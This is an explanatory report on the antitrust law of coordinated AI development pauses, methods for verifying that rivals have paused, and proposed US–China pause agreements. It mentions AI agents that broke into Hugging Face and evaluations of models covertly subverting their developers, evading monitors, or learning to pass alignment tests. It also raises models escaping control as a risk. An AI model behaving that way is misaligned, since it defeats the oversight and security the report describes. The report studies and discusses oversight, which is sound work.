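Section 1 applies only if the companies have made an agreement, which need not be written. A company's own safety policy is not an agreement, even if it mentions competitors. Anthropic can promise to match its rivals' safeguards, and OpenAI can reserve the right to lower its own, without agreeing on anything with each other. Felstead sees little legal risk when each developer decides for itself whether to pause. Similar policies or simultaneous pauses would not be enough to prove an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone does not establish one. Courts look for further evidence, such as messages between the companies or conduct that makes sense for each company only if it expects the others to do the same.

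A rival-conditional pause fits that last description closely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer loses by pausing alone, so a court could reasonably ask why five developers stopped at once. OpenAI had its own reason to stop after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer that recorded such a reason before its rivals acted would be at much less legal risk than one that recorded only what the others were doing.

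Section 1 does not apply to a public offer of a conditional pause if no rival accepts it. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, can treat an unaccepted "invitation to collude" as an unfair method of competition under a separate statute. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts for newspapers. The company's chief executive had used a public call with investors to signal to his main rival that Valassis would end a price war if the rival left Valassis's customers alone.

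A conditional offer to pause has the same structure as Valassis's offer. An AI developer would argue that a pause is meant to protect the public, whereas a truce on prices serves only to raise them. It is uncertain how much this argument would help, and the Valassis settlement does not bind courts. A more precise offer, such as "We will stop training on 1 March if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do", is easier for rivals to accept than a general call for pacing, but also easier for the FTC to challenge. Developers are safer asking the government for a rule, because American law protects companies that lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition.

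Once rivals accept an invitation, the exchange can itself count as an agreement. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films later. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy even though there was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the request with each other.

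Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini made a comparable argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September 2026. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they say the companies' coordination began with the July employees' letter and happened mostly through Amodei's September essay and his rivals' replies the same day. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, who they say will get less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They accept that each company may slow down alone and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

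The subscribers' case looks weak on the public record. The replies set no speed, date or limit on training, and OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators does not restrict what it can sell. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. If the case reaches discovery, though, they could demand the companies' internal messages, which might contain more than the public posts did.

Private assurances are legally riskier for that reason. If one chief executive told another that he would delay his spring training run if she delayed hers, and both runs were then delayed, a court could infer an agreement from notes or testimony. An article in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, reports that by mid-September OpenAI had spent several weeks working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks. The legal risk depends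 largely on what the companies discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares exchanges about attacks, model vulnerabilities and defences to the sharing of cybersecurity information, which the authorities already tolerate. It treats talks about release dates, training spending and the pace of innovation as closer to being unlawful.

A signed agreement proves that the companies agreed, so a court would only have to decide whether the agreement was lawful. Felstead analysed several versions of coordinated pausing and found a formal agreement among developers the most legally risky. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. He also points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold but help prove that competitors made an agreement.

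European Union law raises the same problem, and an American exemption would not protect a pause from it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production, technical development or investment. It also covers coordination that falls short of an agreement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI pause would differ in that developers would be holding back a technology they think might cause harm, not one that would reduce it. Article 101 exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress, but the companies must prove that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition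 remains.

### Ways to make a pause lawful

In September Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation". He was talking about giving the public confidence in the companies' safety work. He is probably right about much of that work, because OpenAI can admit evaluators or publish its perplexity figures without an agreement with a rival. Several current and former US officials also think that companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption. However, neither statement establishes that rivals may agree on how fast to develop their models.

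The routes proposed for that differ in whom they would protect a developer from.

| Route | Federal antitrust agencies | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| A law that orders developers to stop | Strong protection | Strong protection |
| A statutory exemption | Strong protection for the conduct it names | Strong protection for the conduct it names |
| An advance opinion from an agency | Good protection while the opinion stands | No immunity, but the opinion may persuade a court |
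| A standard set by a third party | Protection only if the arrangement is reasonable | Protection only if the arrangement is reasonable |

Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding order are not conspiring. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices, although they said federal officials had known of the scheme and approved. The heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal safety controls and auditing, and would not shield an agreement to slow down.

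Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would let the government stop a model in narrow circumstances. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The order would stop only one developer's model, so rivals could continue. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposed at the end of November would come closer to a joint slowdown because it would apply to every frontier company.

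Congress may take up such ideas in 2027, after Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Any such law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

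Under existing law, a company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department, which may reply in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge the arrangement. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered the AI companies a meeting in September and said that none had asked for one. He was considering updating 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, but that guidance does not cover the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

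Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. They disagreed about how much existing law allows. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for safety, and that the engineers' case may forbid it. If that is right, a business review letter for a pause would have a weak legal basis, and private plaintiffs could still challenge the pause.

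The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would give companies an antitrust exemption to share information and make agreements solely to reduce certain AI security risks, including the reconstruction of a model's capabilities and tampering with its code or training data. A pause meant to keep companies from building models they cannot control would be hard to fit within that exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

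Lawfare suggested in March that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Congress passed the law containing that exemption in 2015 for ten years and has since relied on extensions. The latest expires on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, though the House has voted to extend the law to 2035. If an exemption for a pause expired, developers might have to resume work or risk being sued.

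The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint ventures what Holland & Knight calls "only partial protection". Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the authorities pays only its victims' actual losses, which in the earlier example would be $120 million instead of $360 million. However, the act generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. Two developers could use it to run a safety laboratory together, but probably not to stop each other from training models.

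An outside standards body could instead set safeguards that models must have before release. Each company would take the time it needed to meet the standard, without agreeing with its rivals on how fast to go. One of the Chamber's experts thought this could work under current law, while another warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. If developers also promise each other to stop whenever a model fails the standard, a court could again treat the promise as a limit on output.

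### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

Opponents fear that the leading AI companies would use a safety exemption from antitrust law to protect their position. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies want a barrier against competitors. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

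A pause that binds only the companies that sign it does little to protect them from competition, because outsiders can keep developing and catch up. It protects them more if regulation also holds the outsiders back, which is the combination Ferguson objects to. The leaders could also gain from a pause among themselves by saving the cost of training new models while still charging for old ones. They could do this whether or not the danger was real, so a sincere safety concern would not show that customers were getting a fair deal.

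Felstead wants the law to permit some coordination but opposes a general exemption for AI companies. He favours a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. A narrow exemption might cover only named kinds of training run for a fixed period, and exclude discussion of prices and customers. Congress could let an outside body decide when the danger had passed, so that the companies could not prolong a profitable pause. It could also require the companies to report the details of the pause and their reasons for it to the antitrust agencies. Those reports would help the agencies detect a cartel and show each developer more of what its rivals had promised to stop.

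## How developers can tell what their rivals are doing

A developer that promises to pause if its rival pauses needs to know whether the rival has paused. The payoff table assumed that it always knows. A commitment's condition may depend on how capable the rival's best model is, whether the rival is still training models or automating its research, or how good its safeguards are. Evidence about one of these is often not enough to judge the others.

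The table shows what a competitor can learn from each source of evidence. A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model, and compute records are logs of the work a developer's chips have done.

| Source | Capability of the best model | Training or automated research | Quality of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public releases | A minimum, since unreleased models may be stronger | Only that training took place earlier | Whether outsiders can get round the filters |
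| System cards | The developer's own test results | A partial and dated picture | The developer's own account |
| Outside evaluations | Results for the models evaluators may test | Good evidence, if access is wide enough | Weaknesses that evaluators find in the time they have |
| Staff disclosures | Hints about internal models | Secret projects, if someone risks speaking | Shortcuts and ignored warnings |
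| Compute records | Little, since better methods get more from the same chips | Large training runs on declared chips | Almost nothing |
| Site inspections | Little | How many chips there are and whether any leave | Physical security only |

### Released models and internal ones

Rivals can test a public model on the day it comes out, but its developer may have a much better unreleased one. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and by the autumn it had several unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation of the company by METR, which published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic had finished training what METR calls Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October, so the findings came out at least three months after Model 2 was trained.

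A rival also can't tell why a company hasn't released a model. The company may be showing restraint because the model is dangerous, but it may instead still be testing the model or find it too expensive to run.

Leaving out internal models also distorts estimates of how fast a developer is moving. Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the figure in an earlier system card was about 1.7 and that it rose because of newer internal models. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed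 the same.

Two of Anthropic's three clauses about competitors have a threshold that a doubled pace of progress can meet. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

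A rival who read only the public version could have thought the threshold was still some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading METR's November findings, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The confidence interval extends well below and well above two, so even people with wide access could reasonably disagree. A commitment with this kind of trigger must specify who decides whether it has been met and how sure they must be.

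### Signs of training and automated research

The same chips can train a model and run it for customers, so a pause is hard to see from outside. Scher and Thiergart think power consumption and similar measurements would probably not reliably distinguish training from serving customers if a well-resourced state were trying to hide its training (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Under the pause that the AI Futures Project describes, in which all chips serve outside customers, a data centre might use as much electricity as before.

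Automated research is even harder to observe. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic had promised a rival only that its training compute would grow no faster than before, it could have nearly doubled its rate of progress without breaking the promise, and an inspector checking its compute records would have found no violation.

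Staff are a better source on automation, though their estimates are imprecise. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast, so either the employees overestimated the effect or faster individual work speeds up the whole company by a much smaller factor.

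In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR thought the survey's sample size, framing and level of detail gave it little value as evidence about risk. Earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. A rival that wanted to know whether Anthropic had stopped automating its research would need records of what the models had done, as well as the staff's impressions.

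### Evidence about safeguards

Outsiders can try to get round the filters on a public model, but they cannot see how a developer monitors the agents it runs internally, which is where the trouble at OpenAI started. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's cooperation. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the two groups had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators noticed gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, as planned, they would have based their conclusions on an incomplete record.

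Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often have limited time, information and access to models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies seldom make structured safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. More time would not solve these problems. Developers publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" pacing commitments.

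Her objection applies strongly to a promise such as Anthropic's to match competitors that have strong safety measures, because someone has to judge how strong the measures are. It applies much less to a promise to stop training if a rival stops, because an inspector can check whether a training run is under way without knowing how to make a model safe.

### What embedded evaluators may see

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report.

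Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds architecture details from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when there is a strong enough reason. It encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

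Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions.
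- At the third, where METR is, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those at the second level.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the information. Reuters reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

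On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether its models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. Apollo will assess four claims:

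- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the findings.

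None of the four claims is about how fast OpenAI is developing its models, so even if Apollo did its work perfectly, Anthropic might still not know whether OpenAI had paused.

### Whether the findings reach rivals

Rivals can read published findings, but redactions can remove much of what they would want to know. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

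Rivals therefore received METR's conclusions with much less of the supporting evidence. Those conclusions could be enough for a conditional commitment, because a rival that trusts METR needs to know only whether Anthropic has met the condition, not how it trains its models.

Evaluators do not yet tell developers what their rivals are doing. METR worked with several companies on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capability or safety. A promise to match a competitor's safeguards requires that kind of comparison. A commenter on the report also pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledges that companies could leave the process at any time without saying so, which means a rival might not notice that the checking had stopped.

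METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but these don't necessarily let it compare the two companies. Its embedded team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who cooperate with Anthropic on other projects. The published terms don't appear to require evaluators to tell one company whether another has kept a promise. The companies could add this requirement by agreeing on a question in advance, such as "Has the company started a training run above the agreed size since 1 March?", and having the evaluators publish a yes or no answer for each company.

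### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but the companies it studies give it model access and free use of their models, which it needs and could lose if it fell out with them. METR and Redwood said they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents when they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face incident. They stood by their findings and said they had left out nothing important to their conclusions except the information OpenAI redacted.

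Accenture depends on Anthropic more directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work itself, although the company thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source of funding exists yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, so the $1 billion that critics mention is not simply a fee to Accenture. But Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements and says that an evaluator should not hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. It is hard to see how Accenture meets that standard.

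If Anthropic alone picks and pays the evaluators who confirm that it has paused, OpenAI may discount their findings. The two companies could choose one evaluator together, or each could have a say in who inspects the other. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Those conditions would also make competitors more likely to believe an evaluator.

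### Detecting an activity and verifying compliance

Verifying that a developer has complied with a commitment is usually much harder than detecting a forbidden activity, because it requires showing that nothing forbidden took place. A single leaked message could prove that a company had trained a model in secret, but a year without leaks would not prove that it had stopped training.

Scher and Thiergart, who work on AI governance, survey ways for states to verify each other's compliance, assuming that a well-resourced government might try to cheat. They start with locating AI chips. Developers or states would declare their computing sites, and inspectors would visit to count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. The inspectors would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, while a hidden building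 may be hard to find and several small sites can train one model together.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to show which chip sent it, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

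Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Under "compute accounting", each site keeps a register of its work, which inspectors check for accuracy. The site then shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a forbidden run needs 1 million. If inspectors confirm 95 percent of the site's work, 360,000 hours remain unexplained, too few for the run. If they confirm only 80 percent, 1.44 million remain, which is enough. Even at 95 percent, three such sites could combine their unexplained hours to reach 1.08 million, so inspectors must add up the totals across sites. Scher and Thiergart note that this argument is difficult to make rigorous, and credit Baker and colleagues, whose work was then unpublished, with progress on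 it.

Inspectors could check the register by re-running some of the declared work and comparing the results. If a site lists 100 jobs, five of them false, and inspectors re-run 20 chosen at random, they will miss all five about 32 percent of the time. If they re-run 40, the chance falls to about 7 percent. They would have to do this in a data centre that both sides trust to keep the code and data secret, and building one would be a major project.

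Inspectors also need to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a sealed environment that hides data from both the developer and the inspectors. If the developer runs its model there during both testing and deployment, the inspectors can confirm that the weights are the same. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, though a rival company might find one much harder to carry out.

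Staff can provide evidence that hardware cannot, such as why managers started a project or whether they ignored a warning. Suppose a secret training project needs 50 people and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 64 percent. If AI systems did most of the work and the project needed only ten people, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. Automation could therefore make whistleblowing less likely while also making secret projects more dangerous.

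The table shows how ready these methods were when Scher and Thiergart published their survey in November 2024.

| Method | What it requires | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections and chip counts | Physical access and cameras | Usable at once, if the monitored party agrees |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Staff who can speak freely | Usable, with strong precedents |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Small hardware changes and monitoring | Probably usable after minor modifications |
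| Secure processors that watch what a chip does | Tamper-proof hardware fitted to existing chips | One version likely to take less than two years to design and test |
| Chips that report their location | New chips or an added processor | Probably needs better chip security |
| Re-running declared work | A data centre that both sides trust | Not yet available |

Companies have since begun using embedded evaluators, who could also support several of the other methods. A METR employee at Anthropic might be able to interview staff and read training records long before special chips exist. But an evaluator inside one company sees only what that company controls. If the company secretly rented chips through another firm, the evaluator could miss them unless a chip count or an employee revealed them.

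### How much error a promise can survive

The payoff table can be used to work out how accurate verification must be. Suppose that developer A promises to pause if and only if B does. As before, each developer gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. A can make two mistakes. If B cheats, A misses it with probability *e* and keeps pausing. If B complies, A mistakes this for cheating with probability *f* and races.

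A complying B gets 3 when A reads it correctly and 0 when A does not, so it can expect:

3(1 − *f*)

A cheating B gets 4 when A misses the cheating and 1 when A notices, so it can expect:

4*e* + 1(1 − *e*) = 1 + 3*e*

B does at least as well by complying when 3(1 − *f*) is at least 1 + 3*e*, which simplifies to:

*e* + *f* ≤ 2/3

If A misses cheating 30 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time, its error rates add up to 0.4. B then gets 2.7 by complying and 1.9 by cheating, so the promise deters B from cheating. If A misses cheating 60 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 20 percent of the time, the rates add up to 0.8. B then gets 2.4 by complying and 2.8 by cheating, so the promise no longer deters B.

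The two-thirds limit depends on the payoff from racing alone, which affects B's choice only when A can miss cheating. If racing alone is worth 40, B's expected payoff from cheating is 1 + 39*e*, and with false alarms at 10 percent, B complies only if A misses no more than about 4 percent of cheating. Developers who expect the winner of the race to gain lasting dominance would therefore need far better verification than those who expect a few months of extra sales.

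False alarms do as much damage in this calculation as missed cheating, and the risk of one adds up over time. If inspectors check B every month and wrongly accuse it 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is about 22 percent. A also has a reason to accuse B falsely, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if it races while B is still pausing. Having an outside evaluator decide whether B has cheated reduces that temptation.

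Developers can combine imperfect checks. Suppose one check misses cheating 60 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. These rates add up to 0.7, just too high for the promise to work. If A uses two independent checks and treats an alarm from either as proof of cheating, it misses 36 percent of cheating and gets false alarms 19 percent of the time. The total falls to 0.55, and the promise works. But too many checks make the promise fail again. With eleven, A would catch almost all cheating but would wrongly accuse a complying B 69 percent of the time.

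The checks on a rival also have to be independent. A chip count and an interview with staff fail for different reasons, but two audits that rely on the same false register will probably both miss the cheating. A developer that had paused could reduce false alarms by investigating each one before resuming training, though this would give a rival that was cheating more time.

### What transparency costs

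Evidence that a developer has paused can also help its rivals. Training records may reveal how the developer gets more capability from the same chips, and a competitor that learned this could advance faster once the pause ended. Companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to another firm. Reuters reported two remedies under discussion: company employees would observe the evaluators, and nobody embedded at one company could work at another at the same time.

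Having a company observer in staff interviews and barring individual evaluators from working at two companies both have drawbacks. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and an employee is unlikely to report a hidden training run with an observer in the room. Barring evaluators from working at two companies seems more reasonable, but it leaves nobody who knows both companies well enough to compare them. Two evaluators who work at different companies could still apply the same test and publish only the results.

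Evaluators can become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) had earlier reported that it allows logins to most services only from approved devices and restricts researchers to transcripts from models they have permission to study. An evaluator that held the training records of every frontier developer would be an even more attractive target, which is one reason to let evaluators inspect sensitive records at the company without taking copies.

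A detailed account of a weak safeguard can help criminals get round it, so a developer has a good reason to delay publication until it has fixed the weakness. But the developer can give the same reason when it wants to hide an embarrassing failure. A fixed deadline for publication would limit this. The evaluators could tell the developer about the problem at once, report publicly soon afterwards that it exists and how serious it is, and publish the technical details later.

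The effect on rivals is harder to avoid. If evaluators report that a company has a highly dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI's release clause might allow it to lower its own requirements. A company that is behind may also fear that openness will show its rival how large the lead is. The evaluators could report only whether each company had met the agreed condition, but rivals would then have to trust their judgement without seeing the evidence. The dispute over whether Anthropic's research has sped up by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two shows how much can depend on that judgement. A condition that takes less interpretation to check, such as whether a training run has started, would let developers keep more information secret.

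## Pauses between states and the time left to answer a breach

American law could not stop Chinese developers from continuing if every American company paused. A pause that covered both industries would need each government to promise to restrain its own companies as long as the other did the same. Researchers have drafted such promises in detail, and an economist has calculated how long one might last.

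### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, its recommendation for the United States and China, as a scenario. The two governments delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. According to the economist Gan (2026) in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. An online commenter's *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* also includes a temporary halt to all new training runs at the beginning.

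Each side's restraint depends on being able to check the other's. Both countries would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies would train models only at audited sites and make their research transparent. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the plan, governments would supervise only the companies on their own territory, with no world regulator, but each could check on the rest. Other countries with major AI programmes, or with part of the chip supply chain, would join later. About 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and the monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

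Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen and his co-authors reject a permanent pause because they expect it to collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps when relations between the countries are worse than now. They also think the chance that somebody secretly builds superintelligence grows the longer a pause lasts.

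### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter pause that could last for decades in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that developers are not on track to learn how to align superintelligence before they build it. Their agreement has no restart date and would hold until development could continue safely, a kind of condition that Finke found accurate but hard to turn into a test.

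The draft limits training runs by their total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a new run of that size would be illegal. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, because these would let developers keep building more capable models with the permitted amount of computing.

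Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass the lower limit in 18 days and reach the upper limit in about five years. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out runs that need approval, but it could not finish a prohibited run in a reasonable time.

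The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to join for security and access to AI for permitted uses, or under pressure from sanctions. They consider these other states essential. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement.

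An appendix describes a staged version of the agreement that builds up from the present situation to the full restrictions. Stages would let each government see the other comply before it gave up much itself, as with companies that take turns delaying their training runs. But Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an arrangement is delayed, the more chips will spread and training methods will change, making verification harder. They admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under it.

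### Where the two governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has offered to pause if the other does. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again at the White House in September, where Xi urged safeguards. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

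That meeting did produce a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release as well, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

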